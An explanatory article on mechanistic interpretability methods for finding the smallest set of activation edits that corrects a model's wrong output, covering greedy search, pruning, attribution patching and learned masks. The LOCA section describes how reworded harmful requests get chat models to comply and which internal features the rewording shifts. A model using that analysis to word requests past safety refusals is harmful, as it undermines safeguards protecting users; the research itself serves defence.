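The run count for ranking includes a test after each added edit, and gradient estimates can replace most of the single-unit runs. Pruning takes much less compute when it starts from a small working set found by another method.

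The following invented example has a failing run with a logit difference of −2.0 and three possible edits.

| Edits | Gain | Logit difference | Correct token ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | −0.9 | no |
| B | 0.9 | −1.1 | no |
| C | 0.8 | −1.2 | no |
| A and B | 1.6 | −0.4 | no |
| A and C | 1.5 | −0.5 | no |
| B and C | 2.3 | +0.3 | yes |
| A, B and C | 2.4 | +0.4 | yes |

Ranking by separate gain puts A and B first. Their separate gains add up to 2.0, but together they bring only 1.6, perhaps because they supply some of the same information, and the answer stays wrong. The ranking doesn't show that B and C together bring more than the sum of their separate gains.

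Forward greedy adds A first because it has the largest gain. Adding B would then bring the total to 1.6 and adding C would bring it to 1.5, so it adds B. The answer is still wrong, so it adds C and stops with three edits. It has tested six of the seven possible sets, all except {B, C}, which is the smallest fix set. Once it has added A, it can't reach that set, because it never removes an edit.

Pruning corrects this. Without A the difference is still +0.3, so A can be removed. Removing B or C breaks the fix, so both stay. The order of the tests doesn't matter here, because removing B or C breaks the fix whether it is tested before or after A.

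In the XOR network, pruning is the method that fails. Removing any component other than $v_6$ from the full set of six changes the output, and this is still true after $v_6$ is removed. One-at-a-time pruning therefore ends with $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$, regardless of the order or the number of passes. Forward greedy tests each component alone, finds that $v_1$ works and stops. Running both methods and keeping the smaller result is a precaution that takes little extra compute, but it doesn't guarantee finding the smallest set.

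Forward greedy search can miss two edits that work only together, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit, because neither helps alone. Pruning from a larger working set would keep both.

Automated circuit discovery made backward pruning popular. ACDC, introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), works on edges, the connections from one component to another. It removes an edge if patching it changes the output by less than a threshold. Adolfi and colleagues note that such a fast algorithm is unlikely to solve the minimality problems they prove hard. They describe it as well equipped to find quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why its results often contain superfluous parts. *MechRL* (2026) trains a policy to decide which edges to remove, instead of starting a new search for each behaviour, and finds that the policy transfers to behaviours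 outside its training set. This saves search time but doesn't prove that the resulting circuit is the smallest.

### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

A condition is monotone if adding members to a working set never stops it from working. Hadad and colleagues prove that when this holds, a single pruning pass yields a subset-minimal set. Suppose a smaller set inside the result also works. Then the result has a member, $c$, that the smaller set lacks. When the search tested removing $c$, everything in the smaller set was still present, so by monotonicity the test must have succeeded. The search would then have dropped $c$, which contradicts $c$ being in the result.

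Even then the result may not be the smallest. If A alone flips the answer, and B and C together also flip it, a pass that tests A first will drop it and end with {B, C}.

Hadad and colleagues give a small network that violates monotonicity. For inputs between 0 and 1, it computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + x$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The last term by itself gives the right output. Adding one of the ReLU terms spoils it, and adding the other repairs it. Besides heads that push towards the wrong token, pairs of donor activations that are harmless only together can make a fix set behave in this way. Patching makes this quite likely, because it mixes values from two runs that the model never computed together.

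One can choose a condition that is monotone by construction. Hadad and colleagues require the circuit to match the network on every input in a region, for every set of values that the components outside the circuit could take on inputs from that region or a larger one. Adding a component to such a circuit fixes that component at its normal value, which was already one of the permitted values, so the larger circuit also meets the condition. This argument requires that any mixture of activations from different inputs could arise from some single input, which is a strong assumption for a real network. The equivalent condition for fix sets would require the answer to stay right whichever further units one also overwrites. This is monotone too, but checking it fully takes a run for every subset of the remaining units.

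Verifying a condition over a whole region of inputs is slow even for small vision networks, the only models Hadad and colleagues tested. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, pruning with a check on sampled inputs took about a quarter of a second and left 16 convolutional filters on average. Certifying agreement throughout a small neighbourhood of each input took about 50 minutes and left 19. The longer check was useful because only 46.5% of the circuits from the sampled check held up throughout the neighbourhood, and on three other datasets the figure was between 9.5% and 27.6%. Transformers are still difficult to verify with these tools.

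When a fix set is already small, a simpler way to check subset-minimality is to test every smaller non-empty subset, which requires no assumption about monotonicity. A set of eight edits has 254 such subsets, and a set of twelve has 4,094.

Forward greedy has a guarantee of a different kind, which Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, apply to sets of heads. Let $J(S)$ be the gain from a set $S$, and suppose it never falls when $S$ grows. Suppose also that for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and for any sets $S$ and $T$ with no members in common (up to a size limit),

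$$\sum_{i \in T} \big[J(S \cup \{i\}) - J(S)\big] \;\ge\; \gamma\, \big[J(S \cup T) - J(S)\big]$$

The left side adds up what each member of $T$ contributes when added alone to $S$, and the right side is a fraction $\gamma$ of what they contribute together. A low $\gamma$ means that edits can be much more useful together than they are separately. The greedy set of $k$ edits achieves at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the gain of the best set of $k$.

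In the example with A, B and C, $\gamma$ is 0.69 for sets of two. This value comes from adding B and C to A, where they contribute 0.5 and 0.4 separately but 1.3 together. Greedy search is therefore guaranteed about half the best gain, or 1.15 out of 2.3. Forward greedy did better, with 1.6, but flipping the answer took more than 2.0. A guaranteed share of the best gain may still fall short of the threshold that a fix set has to cross.

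Li and colleagues also measured how badly the assumptions fail. In pools of eight heads, between 17% and 31% of the additions they tested lowered the score, and the worst estimates of $\gamma$ were negative. But their score penalizes overshooting a target as well as falling short, so some of these losses may come from heads that pushed too far in the right direction, which would be harmless in a fix set.

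### Proving that nothing smaller works

Hadad and colleagues also have a way to show how small a circuit could be, using blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of components, at least one of which must be in every working circuit. For fix sets, it is a group of units for which no fix is possible if all of them are left unchanged, so every fix set must include at least one unit from each blocking set.

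If flipping is monotone, a single run can test whether a group of edits is a blocking set. The group blocks if the answer stays wrong when every other edit is applied. In the example, applying only A and C fails, so B alone is a blocking set. Applying only A and B also fails, so C is one too. Every fix set must therefore contain both B and C. Applying just those two flips the answer, so {B, C} is the smallest fix set. This takes three runs, plus one to check that all three edits work together, and doesn't require ranking the edits.

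Any collection of blocking sets defines a hitting-set problem, which is to find the smallest set that contains at least one member of each blocking set. Under monotonicity, the smallest hitting set for all blocking sets is a smallest circuit, or fix set. If only some blocking sets are known, the size of their smallest hitting set is a lower bound on the size of any fix set. For example, if there are seven blocking sets and no two share a member, every fix set has at least seven edits. The hitting-set problem is NP-complete too, but existing solvers often handle it well.

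The algorithm of Hadad and colleagues looks for blocking sets of one member, then two, then three, and computes the smallest hitting set each time. If this hitting set meets the condition, it is the smallest possible result and the search ends. In their experiments, which stopped at blocking sets of three, no circuit was smaller than the hitting-set bound. Some pruned circuits matched it exactly, which proves that greedy pruning had found a smallest set in those cases. The blocking-set algorithm was the slowest of their methods. The halving search was the fastest but found the largest circuits, and pruning was between the two in both speed and circuit size.

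Two problems limit the bound for fix sets in language models. First, blocking sets can be hard to find. Finding every blocking set of one head takes 1,024 runs, and finding every blocking set of two heads can take another half a million. Redundancy also makes small blocking sets rare. If either of two heads is enough to restore the answer, neither blocks alone, and if ten heads are interchangeable, the only blocking set among them contains all ten. Second, the bound depends on monotonicity. If the answer stays wrong when everything except B is overwritten, another donor value may be doing harm, and some fix sets may then contain no member of B. The test would wrongly count B as a blocking set, and the bound would be too high.

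### Ranked and greedy sets in real models

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) applies patching to an easily provoked failure in Pythia-1B. The prompt gives eight labelled examples and then a new description to classify as "dog" or "cat". If all eight labels are "cat", the model answers "cat" for every dog. The donor prompt ends with the same description, but its examples are labelled correctly. Liu overwrote each of the model's 128 heads alone with its activations from the donor prompt. He then ranked the heads by how much of the gap in the probability of "dog" between the two prompts each one recovered.

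| Top-ranked heads overwritten | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 39.1% |
| 4 | 87.6% |
| 8 | 129.8% |

Four heads together recover 87.6%, though no head recovers more than 16.7% alone and simple addition would give at most 66.8%. Liu measures recovery in probabilities, whose non-linearity alone can produce such an excess when they start near zero, so the excess doesn't necessarily mean that the heads work together in any interesting sense. With eight heads, the probability of "dog" exceeds the donor's.

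The result shows that a handful of heads is enough to close most of the gap, but not that four is the minimum. Liu tested only the top-ranked set of four, out of 10,668,000 possible sets among 128 heads. High recovery also doesn't establish how many answers flipped. Even with balanced labels, the model classified only 56% of the dogs correctly, so an edit that fully restores the donor's probability would still leave many of them wrong.

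Liu ran an exact search over whole layers of attention, where it was feasible. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, which makes 560 sets of three. Alone, layer 7 recovers 47.8%, layer 11 recovers 42.4% and layer 10 recovers 25.9%, while no other layer reaches 11%. Ranking would therefore choose layers 7, 10 and 11, which together recover 113.5%, the second-best result of the 560. The best set, layers 7, 8 and 11, recovers 125.4%. Layer 8 does little alone, so this is a mild version of what happened with A, B and C. Ranking still came very close, given that the average set recovers only 18%.

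Single effects can be much more misleading than that. In Llama-3.2-1B, patching attention in the best single layer recovers 6.7%, while patching it in five layers together recovers 89.2%. Anyone who tested only single layers would have concluded that patching attention hardly matters.

Li and colleagues ran a full greedy search over attention heads. Each prompt to Pythia-410M contains 200 symbols, some B and some C, followed by 50 copies of A, and the model has to choose between the words "various" and "successful". Neither word is right, so the experiment has no wrong answer to correct. Raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 shifts the model's preference between the two words, and the search looks for a few heads that account for the shift. The score for a set of heads is the average of two measures. Removal is the share of the shift that disappears when the heads' outputs are set to zero.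 Recovery is how closely the shift reappears when the heads' outputs are replaced with their averages from prompts with the other number of Bs.

The search first ranks all 384 heads by how far their outputs favour one word over the other as the count changes, and keeps 192. It then tests these one at a time, keeps 48, and greedily adds heads from those 48 up to a limit of twelve. This requires testing at most 702 candidate sets, including the 192 single heads, whereas the pool of 48 alone contains about 70 billion sets of twelve. However, the search may discard a head that helps only in combination with another before the greedy stage starts.

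The number of heads it selected depended on the order of the symbols. One head was enough when all the Bs came first, but twelve heads still fell short when the Cs did. For comparison, Li and colleagues took equally many heads from two rankings, one by the same measure as in the first step and one by single-head patching. Adding removal and recovery, for a maximum of 2, gives these scores:

| Order of the symbols | Heads | Greedy | Ranked by effect on the two words | Ranked by single-head patching |
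|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 1.880 | 1.880 | 1.865 |
| alternating | 3 | 1.830 | 1.765 | 1.695 |
| random | about 7 | 1.689 | 1.611 | 1.520 |
| Cs first | 12 | 1.414 | 1.352 | 1.285 |

Greedy search is slightly ahead in three of the four rows. Its advantage is entirely in recovery, and on removal it did slightly worse than the ranking by effect on the two words. Li and colleagues caution that the comparison equalises the number of heads but not the computation used in the search, and that it doesn't isolate the effect of greedy selection. The greedy search optimised the combined score, while the rankings used other measures, so its lead may come from using a better measure rather than from taking account of combinations. Testing this would require ranking the same 48 heads by the same combined score, which they did not do.

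They compared greedy search with exact search in pools of eight heads, where trying all 255 sets is easy. At every size from one to eight, the greedy set scored within 0.043 of the best set, on a score whose maximum is 1. Greedy search worked well there even though the score was clearly not monotone, which is some evidence that it does better on real heads than in the worst case. The comparison doesn't show how well it works on heads outside these pools.

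A good score doesn't make a set unique, either. When the symbols came in random order, three repetitions of the search returned sets of eight, seven and six heads. The two least similar sets shared five heads, out of nine that appeared in at least one of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) similarly reports that, with the task held fixed, changing only how common the input tokens were led discovery methods to structurally different circuits that carried out the same computation.

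## Search guided by gradients

Testing each attention head of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about a thousand runs, which is feasible, but smaller units are too numerous to test one by one. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. A greedy search would have to test nearly all of them again at every step. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect of every edit from three passes through the model.

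### Estimating every edit at once

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, starts from the idea that patching one small unit is a small change, so the model may respond to it almost linearly even though it is not a linear function overall. Take one unit, and let $f$ be the logit difference as a function of that unit's activation, with later layers recomputing as usual. Real patching measures $f(a_{\text{donor}}) - f(a_{\text{failing}})$. Attribution patching follows the tangent at the failing run instead:

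$$f(a_{\text{donor}}) - f(a_{\text{failing}}) \;\approx\; (a_{\text{donor}} - a_{\text{failing}})^{\top}\, \nabla f(a_{\text{failing}})$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ gives the rate at which the logit difference changes as each number in the activation rises. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds these rates for all activations in one backward pass. The estimate therefore requires two forward passes, one on the donor input and one on the failing input, and a backward pass from the failing run's logit difference. Each candidate then takes only a few multiplications.

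Suppose an activation has two values, (1.0, 2.0) in the failing run and (3.0, 1.5) in the donor run, and the gradient is (0.4, −0.6). The estimated gain is 2.0 × 0.4 + (−0.5) × (−0.6) = 1.1.

Nanda estimates that using gradients reduces computation by a factor of about 30,000 when testing every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. He calls such comparisons somewhat unfair, since ordinary patching can also take fewer runs if one patches coarsely first and then splits up only the parts that matter.

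Nanda compared the estimate with real patching on the sentences about John and Mary in the smallest GPT-2. It was close for the outputs of attention heads but poor for whole residual-stream vectors and for the output of the first MLP layer. The model rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, so the size of a change matters relative to the whole stream, and replacing the whole stream is a large change. There are few enough residual-stream vectors to patch them for real instead.

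A tangent is linear, so it leaves out interactions between edits. In the invented example with edits A, B and C, even perfect estimates of the separate gains would rank A and B first, as one-shot ranking did. Nanda therefore recommends the method for generating hypotheses but considers it badly suited to studying several patches at once.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for units that have a large actual effect but get an attribution patching score near zero. Many of these belong to attention heads that attend almost entirely to one token. A head computes how much to copy from each earlier token by comparing a query vector at its own position with a key vector at that token's position, and softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. When one token has nearly all the weight, a slight change in the scores hardly affects the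 weights, so the gradient is close to zero even if the donor's query would shift the attention to a different token.

When only one score $s$ varies, the attention weight follows the curve $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose $s$ is 6 in the failing run and −2 with the donor's key. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at 6 is about 0.0025, so the tangent predicts a drop of only 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. This underestimate could matter a good deal when correcting errors, because a head that attends firmly to the wrong token is a plausible cause of a wrong answer.

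Kramár and colleagues' improved version, AtP\*, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the tangent only for what comes after them:

$$\text{estimate} = (w_{\text{patched}} - w_{\text{failing}})^{\top}\, \nabla_{w}\, \mathrm{LD}$$

Here $w$ is the head's list of attention weights, and $w_{\text{patched}}$ is the same list computed with the donor's query or key. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two more forward passes.

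The other problem is that a unit's effects can cancel. A unit can raise the logit difference directly and lower it indirectly, through a later layer that reacts to the change. Suppose the direct effect is +3.0 and the indirect effect is −2.5, for a true total of +0.5. If the tangent overstates only the indirect effect, by a fifth, it gives −3.0 for that effect and zero for the total, so the search misses the unit.

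AtP\* addresses this with a procedure called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream, and then averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves +3.0. If the model has twelve layers and all the other estimates are zero, the average is 3.0 / 11, or about 0.27. The divisor is eleven because one of the passes blocks the unit's own layer. The average is still too low, but it is no longer zero, so the unit can be detected.

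On a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country, recomputing the attention weights produced most of the improvement for attention units in Pythia-12B. GradDrop helped mainly with a few neurons that the plain estimate had badly underrated. Two of the three worst cases had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which Kramár and colleagues offer as evidence of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation that hid it was between indirect paths.

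Kramár and colleagues find GradDrop less useful when they average over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt pair. GradDrop should be more valuable for a fix set, which concerns one case. But it takes absolute values, which discard the sign, so an edit that strongly favours the wrong token scores as high as one that strongly favours the right one. That is acceptable for finding important units but not for choosing corrections. They also tested mostly noising and have only preliminary evidence on denoising, which a fix set requires.

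### Checking the candidates

Overestimates are easy to correct. If attribution patching ranks a useless head among the top fifty, fifty real runs will expose the error. They will also show whether each head's effect is positive or negative, if the estimate lost that information. An underestimated unit is a bigger problem because it never gets a real run. Kramár and colleagues therefore add a statistical check on the units that the ranking leaves out. They repeatedly patch random subsets of these units and, for each unit, compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effect of any single unit that the ranking missed. The bound assumes that effects roughly add up, so it doesn't cover pairs of units that work only together.

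More recent work looks at the size of the errors. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error for one unit as

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $\delta$ is the donor activation minus the failing one, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. They compute the first term with one additional backward pass. The absolute size of this term, divided by that of the plain estimate, is their reliability score. A score near 1 means that curvature could change the estimate's size or even its sign, so the experimenter should correct or patch that unit first. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that splits the patch into five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

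According to Zhang and Wang, the curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network rather than the patched unit. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the unit's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the unit's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than leaving it uncorrected. They conclude that local remedies such as AtP\* are incomplete. This seems right, but the 750% figure doesn't measure AtP\*'s error. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses MLP neurons' values after the activation function, so it never applies that correction.

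The same mathematics shows that estimates for single units leave out interactions between edits. Applying edits $i$ and $j$ together adds a cross term, $\delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\, \delta_j$, to the sum of their separate effects. B and C have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects because their cross term is positive. Computing these terms for all pairs would take a number of passes that grows with the square of the number of units, which brings back the heavy computation that attribution patching was supposed to avoid.

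Real measurements of some units can also improve the estimates for the rest. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that a few components account for most of the error (80% came from the top four in one illustration on GPT-2), and that a large estimate is not a reliable sign of a large error. Many errors on a single prompt have the same sign, so the correction patches a small sample of units and adds their median error to every unmeasured estimate. The remaining runs are used to verify the largest estimates. With 256 real measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, in the same running time as using every measurement for verification.

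This helps a fix-set search less than you might expect from the percentages, because adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate leaves their order unchanged. A unit that ranked too low among them still ranks too low. Zhang and colleagues also learn a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts of the same task. That could change the order, but it requires existing measurements on similar prompts.

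### LOCA: a greedy search over feature directions

LOCA (local, causal explanations), a method published in May 2026, uses gradients to search for very small edits. It deals with requests that a chat model refuses when they are worded plainly but answers when they are reworded in a certain way. The failing run uses the reworded prompt, the donor run uses the plain prompt, and the right output is a refusal. Each edit moves the residual-stream vector at one token along the direction of one sparse autoencoder feature until its value in that direction matches the donor's. All edits in a search are in the same layer.

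1. Match the tokens. Each token of the reworded request needs a partner in the plain one. The chat template adds the same tokens after both, and these match one to one.
2. Measure the gap. The objective $\mathcal{L}$ is the KL divergence between the two runs' probabilities for the first token of the response. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same.
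3. Estimate how much each possible edit would change $\mathcal{L}$.
4. Apply the edit with the best estimate, which means patching it for real.
5. Recompute the gradient with this edit in place, and return to step 3.
6. Stop when the first token matches the donor's, or after 20 edits.

The score in step 3 is attribution patching for a single direction:

$$\text{score}(i, v) = \big(v^{\top}\, \nabla_{h_i} \mathcal{L}\big)\,\big(v^{\top} h^{\text{donor}}_{m(i)} - v^{\top} h_i\big)$$

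Here $h_i$ is the current vector at token $i$, $m(i)$ is the token's partner in the donor run, and $v$ is a unit-length feature direction. The most negative score is best because the aim is to reduce the divergence. If the search picks several features at the same token, LOCA sets the activation's component in the space they span to the donor's value. Features are usually not at right angles, so setting them one at a time would disturb those already set.

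Gradients are indispensable here. In one of the cases that LOCA's developers describe in detail, the prompt has about 670 tokens and the feature numbers run past 125,000, which makes more than 80 million possible edits. At 100 runs a second, testing each of them once would take more than nine days, and the search would have to start over after every edit. LOCA selects 20 edits in about seven seconds. (The experiments continued to 20 and recorded when the first token matched. Stopping at that point would be faster.)

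The gradient estimates are accurate enough to guide the search. LOCA's developers compared the predicted and actual changes in divergence for all 28,000 edits, across 200 prompt pairs and seven layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and found a correlation of 0.81. The largest errors were in layer 3, where the most computation remains between the edit and the output. The check covers only edits that LOCA selected, so it cannot reveal good edits that the estimate ranked too low.

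### How many edits it takes

The experiments cover four chat models and compare LOCA with two earlier gradient methods, which the developers adapted to the task.

| Model | Average number of edits | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 to 8 | early layers |
| Gemma-3-27B | about 9 | from 36 |
| Qwen | 10 | 22 |
| Gemma 2 | 12 | 10 |

The two baselines mostly failed to restore the refusal, even with 20 edits. Both come from research into which features cause refusal in general, and both average the gradient over token positions, so they are at a disadvantage in correcting one particular case. Earlier steering work did restore refusals, but it changed the activation at every token of the prompt, often 50 to 200 tokens.

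The averages can understate how many edits are needed, because a case that 20 edits didn't correct was counted as 20, although the real number is higher or doesn't exist. This matters least where LOCA nearly always succeeds, such as at layer 7 on Llama, where its success rate reached 100%. The number of cases also varies. One set of experiments drew 50 prompt pairs at random, while another had 334 eligible pairs for Gemma 2 and 222 for the Qwen model. Small differences between rows of the table therefore mean little, especially as the layers differ too.

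The sets of edits that LOCA finds may not be the smallest that fix the failure. LOCA is a forward greedy search that relies on estimated gains, so a set it finds may still work with some edits removed. For a set of six edits, 62 runs would be enough to test every smaller nonempty subset.

To find out why LOCA does better than the baselines, its developers tested two reduced versions on Gemma. One averages the gradient over tokens, as the baselines do, but still uses each token's own difference from the donor. The other gives each token its own gradient but ranks all edits only once, at the start. Full LOCA beat both on every measure. The second version otherwise scores edits the same way as full LOCA, so the gap between them measures the benefit of recomputing the scores.

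The cross term explains this benefit. After edit $i$, the gradient at unit $j$ has changed by approximately $H_{ji}\,\delta_i$. The new score for $j$ therefore includes the interaction between the two edits, $\delta_j^{\top} H_{ji}\, \delta_i$, and LOCA computes this for all remaining candidates from one new gradient. However, it only accounts for interactions with edits it has already selected, so it can still miss two edits that help only in combination.

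Pairing the tokens of the two requests at random worked about as well as pairing tokens with similar activations. The developers suggest that most tokens of the plain request carry the same safety-related information, so any of them can serve as the donor. If so, the edits may supply a general signal to refuse and little that is specific to the request.

### Two fix sets for one failure

On the same case in Llama, LOCA's search needed two edits when run at layer 11 and five when run at layer 3. The feature descriptions come from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue that shows which texts activate each feature.

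| Layer | Token | What the feature responds to | Change | Divergence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | template word that introduces the model's turn | harmful requests | +1.50 | 0.77 |
| 11 | punctuation in the request | requests for code | −1.48 | 0.04 |
| 3 | piece of a word in the request | generic text, no clear pattern | −0.79 | 4.03 |
| 3 | template word that introduces the model's turn | newsletters, cookies, logging in | −0.39 | 2.71 |
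| 3 | punctuation in the request | text about chemical companies | −0.87 | 0.99 |
| 3 | a full stop elsewhere in the request | text about chemical companies | −1.20 | 0.77 |
| 3 | template marker that ends the user's turn | harmless questions | +0.70 | 0.40 |

The edits at layer 11 suggest that the reworded prompt weakened the model's representation of the request as harmful and made it look more like an ordinary request for code. Reversing both changes restores the refusal, but one edit may be enough. The first doesn't work alone, because the refusal came back only after the second. The developers don't report whether the second works alone, which one more run would show.

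The edits at layer 3 explain the same failure much less clearly than those at layer 11. Two of them are at the same tokens as the layer 11 edits but involve features with quite different descriptions. The developers read the first edit as evidence that the model took part of the request to be harmless, which is a lot to infer from a feature with no clear pattern. The last edit is even harder to explain, because it finally makes the model refuse by strengthening a feature associated with harmless questions. The developers think they have probably misunderstood the feature. Alternatively, the edit may work by disturbing the activation, whatever the feature means. Changing the activation by the same amount in random directions would help to decide between these explanations.

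Both sets meet the definition of a fix set for this case, and the choice of layer determines which one LOCA finds. The tokens it edits change with depth in other cases too. In early layers, it mostly edits tokens in the request itself. In middle layers, it edits more of the template tokens that follow the request, and the request tokens it edits are mostly punctuation.

### What the first token shows

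LOCA counts a case as corrected when the patched response and the refusal have the same first token. This makes testing fast because it doesn't require generating a whole response. But a refusal and a compliant answer can both begin with "I". The two responses started with the same word in 102 of 1,018 prompt pairs (10.0%) in Llama and in 82 of 1,504 (5.5%) in Gemma 2. Such pairs count as corrected before any edit, and the divergence may be so small that the search has almost nothing to reduce. Most of them come from a few types of rewording, so an experimenter can largely predict where the test will be useless and leave those cases out.

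A model may also decline at first and then answer the request later in the same response, which was one of LOCA's failure cases. The objective covers only the first token, so the search does not penalize an edit that changes only the opening of the response.

As a check, the developers generated whole responses for 50 randomly chosen Llama cases and had an automatic classifier judge whether the model had complied. LOCA did better than both baselines at every layer. But the developers acknowledge that the classifier sometimes marks a compliant response as harmless, which makes any method that aims at refusal look better than it is. A more serious limitation is that they generated these responses after all 20 edits. The result supports the claim that 20 edits by LOCA restore more refusals than 20 by the baselines, but it doesn't show that the first six or eight are enough to make the model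 refuse throughout its response. Testing that would take only one more response per case, generated as soon as the edits change the first token.

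## Learned masks and smallest-size changes

Greedy searches, including LOCA's, choose edits one at a time. Learned-mask methods instead give every unit an adjustable switch and train all the switches together, with a penalty on how many are on. Training can turn an edit on early and turn it off later, whereas forward greedy search never removes an edit it has chosen.

### A price for every edit

Let $a_i$ be the value that unit $i$ computes in the failing run and $r_i$ its replacement, which may come from a donor run or from training. The switch $z_i$ is 1 if the experimenter edits the unit and 0 if not, so later layers receive

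$$\tilde{a}_i = (1 - z_i)\,a_i + z_i\,r_i$$

and the objective is

$$\min_{z}\;\; \mathcal{L}(z) + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model still is from the right answer. A simple choice is the amount by which the logit difference falls below zero. The sum is the number of edits, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one.

The penalty per edit has to suit the case. In the invented example with edits A, B and C, the failing run has a logit difference of −2.0. A alone raises it to −0.9, while B and C together raise it to +0.3. With a penalty of 0.5 per edit, {B, C} has the lowest loss, at 0 + 1.0 = 1.0. With a penalty of 1.0, A alone has the lowest loss, at 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9, and the answer stays wrong. An experimenter who wants a fix set therefore has to train with several penalties and keep the smallest set that flips the answer.

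With the right penalty weight, the minimum of this objective is the smallest fix set, so finding it is as hard as before. Gradient descent can search for a good solution quickly, but it needs quantities that change smoothly, and a switch can only be 0 or 1.

### Making a yes/no choice differentiable

If each switch can take any value between 0 and 1, training might leave thousands of units slightly edited. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) introduced a switch that varies smoothly but can still be exactly off. The paper used it to remove weights from a network during training, and it also works for activations.

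Their switch is random, and training adjusts the odds. Each switch has one trainable number, $\theta$. On every training step, the computer draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and calculates

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln u - \ln(1-u) + \theta}{\tau}\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1,\, \max(0,\; 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ controls how strongly $s$ favours the two ends. The second formula stretches $s$ to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and cuts off whatever lies outside 0 and 1. Every $s$ below about 0.083 therefore gives a switch that is exactly off. Louizos and colleagues call the resulting distribution the hard concrete. With $\tau = 0.5$, it behaves as follows:

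| $\theta$ | Exactly off | In between | Exactly on | Setting after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 86% | 13% | 1% | 0 |
| 0 | 23% | 54% | 23% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 86% | 1 |

For a given $u$, the setting $z$ changes smoothly with $\theta$ whenever it lies strictly between 0 and 1, so gradients can pass through it. The penalty is also smooth, because it adds up each switch's probability of not being off, $\sigma(\theta + \tau \ln 11)$, instead of counting switches. After training, each switch takes the fixed setting in the last column, without a random draw.

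A switch that ends up near $\theta = 0$ is still half on. The experimenter has to round it to on or off, then run the model again to check that the answer is still right. Training also doesn't guarantee that every remaining edit is necessary, so backward pruning is a sensible last step.

### Differentiable masking

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, applied hard concrete switches to the activations of an LSTM language model. An LSTM, which predates the transformer, reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward. They trained the switches and the replacement values together, so they needed no donor run.

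"Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking" studied whether a verb agrees in number with its subject and whether the model associates gender with certain words. For each, it looked for a few units whose replacement changes the model's predictions, and about five of the 1,300 units were enough. Differentiable masking was fast and found better solutions than REINFORCE, an older technique that tries random on/off settings and makes the successful ones more likely. This is expected, since REINFORCE learns only from the score of each setting and therefore gets a very noisy signal.

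De Cao and colleagues trained their masks on datasets to locate a phenomenon, not to correct an error. The small number of units they found is encouraging, but an LSTM with 1,300 units is far easier to search than a current transformer.

### Activation scaling

A multiplier can replace the switch. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, attach one trainable number $\alpha_i$ to each activation vector and compute

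$$\tilde{h}_i = (1 + \beta\,\alpha_i)\,h_i$$

With $\beta = 1$, a positive $\alpha_i$ strengthens the vector, −1 removes it, and anything below −1 reverses it. The method needs no replacement value, but it can only rescale what the model has already computed, so it can't add the right city if the model's activations don't contain it.

One of their two tasks gives the model a false statement and then a question: "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:". The correct token is "Berlin" and the wrong one "Paris". The other task uses sentences like the one about John and Mary. They train the multipliers to work in both directions, so that the correct token wins when $\beta = 1$ and the wrong one wins when $\beta = -1$. Writing $\mathrm{LD}^{+}$ and $\mathrm{LD}^{-}$ for the two logit differences, $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ for the two sets of output probabilities and $p$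 for the unedited ones, the objective for one prompt is to minimise

$$\underbrace{\max(0,\, m - \mathrm{LD}^{+}) + \max(0,\, m + \mathrm{LD}^{-})}_{\text{flip the answer}} \;+\; \lambda_F \underbrace{\big[D(p^{+}\,\|\,p) + D(p^{-}\,\|\,p)\big]}_{\text{leave other tokens alone}} \;+\; \lambda_M \underbrace{\textstyle\sum_i |\alpha_i|}_{\text{stay sparse}}$$

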